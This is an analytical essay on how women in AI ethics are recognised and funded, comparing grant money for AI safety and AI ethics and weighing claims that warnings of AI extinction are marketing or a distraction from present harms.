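Popular culture has a similar bias. University of Cambridge researchers found that only nine of the 116 AI professionals in influential films were women. Men made up 92% of the AI scientists and engineers on screen, compared with 78% of the real workforce, and a third of the scientists were portrayed as geniuses.

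The most direct evidence comes from inside Google, though much of it is Gebru and Mitchell's own account. They told Simonite that colleagues left them out of meetings and denied them credit when their work had an impact. In September 2020, 40 Google employees met to discuss the future of language models and invited nobody from the Ethical AI team, although two other teams working on responsible AI attended. That summer, a colleague had praised a new text generator on a mailing list. Gebru replied with another woman's warning that such systems could produce racist and sexist language, but the next people to write responded to the original message, not to hers.

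Gebru received a lot of attention outside Google. *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher* (Kahn, 2020) covered the criticism of the company two days after she left. By mid-December, about 6,900 people, including 2,600 Google employees, had signed a petition against her dismissal, and nine Democrats in Congress had written to Google's chief executive. *Nature* named her among ten people who helped shape science, and *TIME* among its 100 most influential people, according to NISO's *Dr. Timnit Gebru*. Buolamwini has testified in Congress and discussed face recognition with President Biden, and Brookings repeats a description of her as "the conscience of the AI revolution." When Hinton spoke, O'Brien and Fast Company both published the women's criticisms within days, but reporters were now asking them to comment on his warning instead of their own.

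So the claim of erasure is wrong about the field's best-known women, at least if it means that nobody has heard of them. But some of their fame came from the dismissal. Fortune's *Timnit Gebru* (2021) is an entry in a list of leaders, and much of it is about her departure. The fame of a few women is also little evidence about whether the industry overlooks the hundreds of women in WAIE's directory, as Shah-Dand says it does.

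Companies also didn't always act on warnings that got attention. Months after the dispute over the parrot paper, Google announced that language models would play a larger part in its search engine. AI companies didn't stop developing the technology after Hinton's warning either, so his fame and Turing Award, computing's highest honour, did not guarantee him influence over products.

### Citations and co-authorship

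Citations would be a better test than honours, because they record whom researchers credit. A good study would compare papers by women and men on the same subject, published at about the same time in similar venues, to see whether the women's papers are cited less. The Gradient's *The Far-Reaching Impact of Dr. Timnit Gebru* says that many of Gebru's papers have hundreds of citations, but one successful author's record can't show whether there is a general gap.

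*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, a late-2025 study by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, doesn't show who is credited for warning about AI harms. It measures co-authorship, and a safety researcher could cite Gebru in every paper without ever writing one with anybody in AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller deliberately left out citations because they consider them a noisy sign of influence. The study also doesn't compare women with men.

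Roytburg and Miller found that few people connect AI safety and AI ethics. A researcher in one field could reach one in the other within five steps through shared co-authors in 16.9% of cases, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the field labels at random. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the fields, but the figure was 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration comes from the general shape of the network. With few shared colleagues, safety researchers may be less likely to learn what ethics researchers have already found, though the study can't confirm this.

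Silva offers some evidence that labels affect credit. Silva identified 254 papers focused on race among 69,290 conference papers, and only three of their abstracts described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. The others included papers showing that toxicity filters and alignment training, both safety measures, hurt speakers of African American English. Part of the split between ethics and safety is automatic because Silva's definitions class most work on social bias as ethics, but Silva coded the abstracts' vocabulary separately. When public debate turned to "AI safety" in 2023, a journalist looking for the field's pioneers could easily have missed people who had spent years documenting discrimination, because they had mostly done it under another name.

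### Writing the history down

Shah-Dand's remedy is to keep a record. On 4 April 2024, Women in AI Ethics published "The AI Ethics Revolution — A Brief Timeline", which opens by rejecting the myth that "genius men in Silicon Valley" are solely responsible for advances in AI. In a collection of interviews that August, Women in AI Ethics (2024) directed readers to the timeline and complained that the usual story of AI understates what women have done.

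Brookings, a research institute in Washington, tried something similar in 2025 with a list of "(un)hidden figures". Tech Policy Lab's *Article highlights contributions of women in AI* (2025) explains that the compilers reviewed women's public accomplishments, looked for prominence outside the industry, and asked others in the field to confirm the choices. That method suits a list of honours, but it favours women who already have some recognition.

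Unlike a list of names, a timeline can show who said what first. Gender Shades appeared five years before Hinton left Google, and Stochastic Parrots appeared more than two years before he left. Other people had warned of a machine takeover before any of this, so a fair timeline would need to track each danger separately.

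## Who is funded, and which risks get attention

Shah-Dand's May 2023 essay for Women in AI Ethics, prompted by Hinton's departure from Google, is largely about money. She wrote that investors fund men on "little more than vibes" while women get a fraction as much. Race and gender, she said, are a key factor even in who receives charitable grants, and foundations keep giving to organisations that already have plenty. She argued that work on AI's harms therefore relies on unpaid women, while wealthy men and their "well-funded representatives" decide the technology's direction. She recommended hiring women and funding minority-led work on tech ethics.

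The essay contains little data, and Shah-Dand's main evidence is the organisation she runs. She cites Oxfam's estimate that women's unpaid care work is worth $10.9 trillion a year, but that figure is irrelevant to AI ethics. She gives no breakdown of grants by race or sex, and no count to support her statement that white men lead most "ethical AI" organisations.

### How Women in AI Ethics pays its way

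Shah-Dand wrote that she had mostly funded Women in AI Ethics (WAIE) herself since 2018. An undated page about the directory on Lighthouse3's site lists WAIE's income as money from her firm, donations and ticket sales. Foundations first supported WAIE in 2022, when the Ford Foundation and Omidyar Network helped pay for a campaign called "I am the future of AI". The campaign had collected more than 40 stories of careers in the field by June 2023.

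The five-year report by Women in AI Ethics also names Microsoft, the Mozilla Foundation and two AI software companies among its funders and sponsors. At least five of the 22 other donors sat on the organization's advisory board. The report thanks more than 60 volunteers and supporters, and gives the number of volunteer hours as an infinity sign. It gives no amounts of money, so outsiders can't check how much Shah-Dand herself contributed.

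All this fits her description of an organisation that runs on unpaid work and its own circle, but it doesn't explain why WAIE runs that way. Foundations may have turned WAIE down because of who runs it, or because they doubted that lists and events change hiring. WAIE may also have applied to very few of them.

Some organisations led by women of colour have received much larger grants. In August 2023 Ford gave $1.33 million over three years to Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League, and $1.1 million over two years to the research institute Gebru founded after working at Google. These grants count against the idea that foundations simply overlook women of colour. They fit Shah-Dand's other complaint better, since both founders were already famous and Ford had funded both organisations before.

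Shah-Dand used "I am giving up", her 2024 April Fools' post for Women in AI Ethics (WAIE), to criticise how the ability to raise money passes for the ability to lead. One of WAIE's advisers had just told her that she sounded exhausted, and suggested handing the work to a better-funded organisation if WAIE missed its fundraising goal. She thought this would be a huge step backwards, but in the post she pretended to take the advice. She wrote that WAIE would choose her successor behind closed doors, that his connections would let him "fundraise effortlessly", and that an AI agent would deal with complaints. Only the postscript reveals that the post is a joke. She did not resign, and she signed the five-year report as founder the following month.

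### Venture capital

Women's share of venture capital depends heavily on what counts as a woman-founded company. PitchBook's *AI Megadeals and Capital Concentration Define 2025 for Female Founders* reports that American start-ups with at least one female founder raised $73.6 billion in 2025. That was a record 27.7% of all US venture capital, up from 19.9% in 2024, according to Refresh Miami's *Female funding sets record nationally but there’s more to this story*. Finney's *The Receipts*, using PitchBook's data, reports that all-women teams got 2.1%, compared with 1.2% in 2008.

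Hinchliffe (2026) points out in *A record year for female founders wasn't quite what it seemed* that the record depends on two AI companies. Anthropic, which Daniela Amodei co-founded, and Scale AI, which Lucy Guo co-founded but left in 2018, together raised more than $30 billion. PitchBook's figures imply a total US market of about $266 billion. Without that $30 billion, the women-founded share would be about 18.5% ($43.6 billion out of $235.7 billion), lower than in 2024, although the 2024 figure also includes anything the two companies raised that year.

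The figures for all-women teams don't quite agree. A 2.1% share would be about $5.6 billion, well above the $3.7 billion in PitchBook's *2024 US All In Female Founders in the VC Ecosystem*, yet Hinchliffe reports that such teams raised less in 2025 than before. Both can be right only if PitchBook has since revised its 2024 figure upwards. By any of these figures, Shah-Dand is right that women without male co-founders get very little.

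A low share doesn't prove that investors are biased, because it also depends on how many women seek funding and in which industries. *Venture dollars to female founders doubled to a record $73 billion* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that women-founded start-ups have historically earned more than twice as much revenue per dollar invested as those founded by men. Investors may be passing over good companies, but a start-up that raises little also has to rely on sales, which raises the ratio. Men make up 82% of decision-makers at American venture firms with at least $50 million under management.

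Her complaint that money goes to those who already have it has stronger support. In 2025, 0.05% of American venture deals accounted for half of total deal value, according to PitchBook-NVCA (2026), a quarterly report. Fundraising by venture firms is similarly concentrated, with five firms raising 73.1% of all new commitments in the first quarter of 2026 (PitchBook-NVCA, 2026, next edition).

More venture capital for women would not necessarily mean more money for work on AI's harms. Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion in July 2025, the largest seed round on record, from investors who expect a return. Research on wrongful arrests or biased hiring seldom offers one, so it depends mostly on grants.

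### Grants for AI safety and AI ethics

AI safety has one very large donor, Coefficient Giving. The foundation's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna.

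The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform for public grant proposals, lists 13 funders as of 1 November. Their expected giving for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion, and the five largest account for almost 90% of it.

| Funder | Expected AI safety giving, 2026 | How applicants reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | Mostly finds grantees itself; some open calls |
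| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | No application route for AI safety |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | Mostly finds grantees itself; no call open |
| Macroscopic | $100 million | Mostly finds grantees itself; ignores most proposals |
| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | Takes no unsolicited requests |

These are rough estimates, and the total counts some money twice because funders on the list give to one another. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had not published a list of its AI grants by November.

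A comparable total for AI ethics is hard to give. The best-known recent commitment came in October 2025, when Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations, promised $500 million over five years (Omidyar Network, *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society*, 2025). Three of the ten, Ford, Omidyar and Mozilla, had already supported WAIE. The promise averages $100 million a year, whereas Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026 alone.

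Humanity AI also covers much more than AI ethics. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists five areas: democracy, education, culture, labour and security. The foundations have pooled only a small part of the money. *10 of the Biggest U.S. Foundations Just Pooled $18 Million* (Cummings, 2026) reports that the pooled fund had a little over $18 million by May 2026, of which $8 million had gone to 12 organisations. The foundations award the rest through their own programmes, where an outsider can't easily tell which grants they would have made anyway.

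The categories also overlap. The OpenAI Foundation's programme includes AI's effects on young people, which an ethics researcher would also study, and Humanity AI's security area includes driverless cars. Neither total includes government research spending or companies' spending on their own ethics and safety teams. Neither source breaks down grants by recipients' race or sex, so Shah-Dand's claim about bias in philanthropy remains untested.

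How safety funders find grantees does support her claim of a "self-fulfilling cycle". A foundation that looks for grantees itself will mostly find people it has heard of, as employers do when they hire through referrals. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars within several years, with most of that money held up because there are only "a tiny number" of advisers. In 2026 some people in AI governance warned that this new wealth would go to established institutions in a few cities and miss people doing unpaid work in places such as Lagos and Jakarta.

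Coefficient Giving now makes decisions faster, which helps applicants who are easy to vouch for. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, is setting up. The medal is a good reason to trust him, but few newcomers have a comparable credential. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, makes small grants to newcomers, some after a 15-minute application. By November 2026 it had made 1,276 of these grants, worth $9.15 million in total, less than the single grant for Tsimerman's institute.

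Safiya Noble has warned that philanthropy is retreating from feminist research just when AI makes it more necessary. She thinks funders dislike this research because it also criticises philanthropy. This account comes from a single attendee, the blogger flotisserie, who describes the Stanford panel in *Gender, Power and AI*. The organisers' summary, the Clayman Institute's *Gender, Power, and AI*, mentions a shared concern about unequal funding but not Noble's claim. Humanity AI is some evidence that foundations still care about AI's social effects, although none of its five areas names gender or race.

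### Is talk of extinction marketing?

In the same 2023 essay, Shah-Dand called the tech billionaires' public fear of existential risk a marketing ploy. She argued that fear helps sell AI, as it does guns, and brings free media coverage. She added that words such as "sentience" and "singularity" shift responsibility and liability from wealthy creators to their machines.

Companies do have an incentive to talk this way. A firm that warns of its product's enormous power is also advertising that power to investors. Governments will want its executives' advice, and the executives can use the occasion to argue for rules that suit them. If people imagine AI as a being with a will of its own, they may blame the software for a wrongful arrest and forget who sold it and who relied on it.

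*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human-like, supports the point about blame. It warns that organisations may obscure the human decisions around AI systems by overstating how independent those systems are. But they can do this without mentioning extinction, for example by describing a chatbot as a colleague.

There is little evidence that warnings about existential risk from AI attract investment. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) considered the question in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* and found none. Funding for generative AI had grown nearly eightfold in a year, but they think ChatGPT caused both that growth and the concern about risk. The timing supports them, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, several months before the best-known warnings. However, they didn't measure how investors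 respond to warnings, and Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

Many of those who warn of extinction from AI have no AI product to sell. Swoboda and colleagues point out that academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, as well as executives. Researchers can also gain from a frightening subject, especially now that it attracts more than a billion dollars a year in grants, but that motive differs from the one Shah-Dand describes.

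Some donors on the safety side want AI's makers to bear more of the blame. One is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who provided just over half of the money in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. His priorities include liability laws, speed limits and off-switches for AI, according to Manifund. One of the main extinction scenarios also involves people, not a sentient machine, being to blame, because they use AI to make biological weapons.

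Shah-Dand's suspicion is more reasonable where AI wealth pays for safety work. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, gets richer as OpenAI does. Other funders have tried to limit such conflicts of interest. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Coefficient Giving said in October 2026 that it will by default donate any stake it takes in an AI company to the Against Malaria Foundation, to keep its policy grants independent.

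Shah-Dand also argued that the billionaires' concern was feigned because none of them intended to stop investing. But people can sincerely fear a technology and still build it if they expect a rival to build it otherwise. She quoted Hinton giving this excuse. It may be a poor excuse, but someone who needs one probably believes in the danger.

Gebru (2022) had made a different criticism five months earlier in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*. She described the effective altruism movement as "overwhelmingly white" and male, and argued that its ideology was driving AI research and speeding up a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety. Shah-Dand's essay doesn't mention effective altruism, and the two arguments are hard to combine, because an ideology can drive research only if people believe in it, while calling something a marketing ploy implies that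 its promoters don't. Gebru's account better explains donors like Moskovitz and Tuna, who are giving away a fortune to address these risks.

### Does it draw attention from present harms?

Even sincere warnings could crowd out other problems, as many on the ethics side complain. Shah-Dand comes close to the same complaint in her essay when she describes the tech bros' warnings as part of a plan to distract the media. If the warnings were crowding out other problems, the effect should show up in policy, public interest or grants.

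After the warnings of spring 2023, governments differed in which risks they emphasized. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and Buolamwini called it quite comprehensive, though an order can mention a harm without doing much about it. Two days after the order, three of the four discussions of risk at the British government's AI Safety Summit were about subjects linked to existential risk. The government said that an international meeting suited global dangers, and that other bodies were already dealing with bias and misinformation.

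More recent setbacks for rules on bias have had causes other than worry about extinction. Colorado planned to make companies test for bias in AI systems that affect decisions about health care, hiring or housing. As the Clayman Institute recounts, Elon Musk's company xAI sued, the US Department of Justice joined the suit, and the final bill was much weaker. President Trump had already issued an order against "woke AI" that treated work on bias as ideological.

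Public interest in AI ethics also persisted after spring 2023. Google searches for its best-known advocates and organisations mostly held steady or rose, and several advocates gained Twitter followers faster than before. But ChatGPT had made people curious about AI in general, so interest in ethics might have grown even more without the talk of extinction.

The grant figures are better evidence, because they show where the money comes from. None of the ten foundations in Humanity AI appears among the 13 safety funders that Manifund lists. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that the big safety donors, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had been in the field for a long time, and that few new donors had arrived with large sums. If safety donors would never have funded AI ethics, the growth in safety funding takes little money from ethics. That growth can still draw researchers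 towards the better-paid subject, but these figures don't measure that effect.

In environmentalism, concern about a distant danger doesn't seem to have displaced concern about an immediate one. Rich countries had mostly brought air pollution under control before they turned to climate change, and poorer countries never stopped worrying about air pollution. The parallel with AI is imperfect because most people who worry about future climate disasters also care about present pollution, while many in AI ethics consider the extinction scenario baseless.

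The only experiments to test for distraction directly found no consistent effect. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news items about existential threats from AI, others read about its present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Those who read about existential threats became more worried about catastrophe. In one experiment they also rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.051). This effect did not recur in the last and largest experiment, with 4,800 people. In every group, participants thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

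A survey participant can worry about both dangers, but a minister with one bill to pass or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* draws a similar distinction and treats the effects on institutions, funding and regulation as an open question. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI make well-documented harms less visible.

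Some people on the safety side think the two camps are really competing for status. On this view, accepting the extinction warning raises the standing of those who gave it, along with everything else they believe, and lowers the standing of those who dismissed it. Talk of extinction could then harm the ethics side even while both budgets grow. Shah-Dand should find this plausible, because she also thinks that the recognised experts set the agenda. But a critic who considers the danger imaginary can call it a distraction without a theory of status, because any time a government spends on an imaginary danger is wasted. So part of the quarrel over distraction is a disagreement about how likely the catastrophe is, which grant totals and opinion surveys can't settle.
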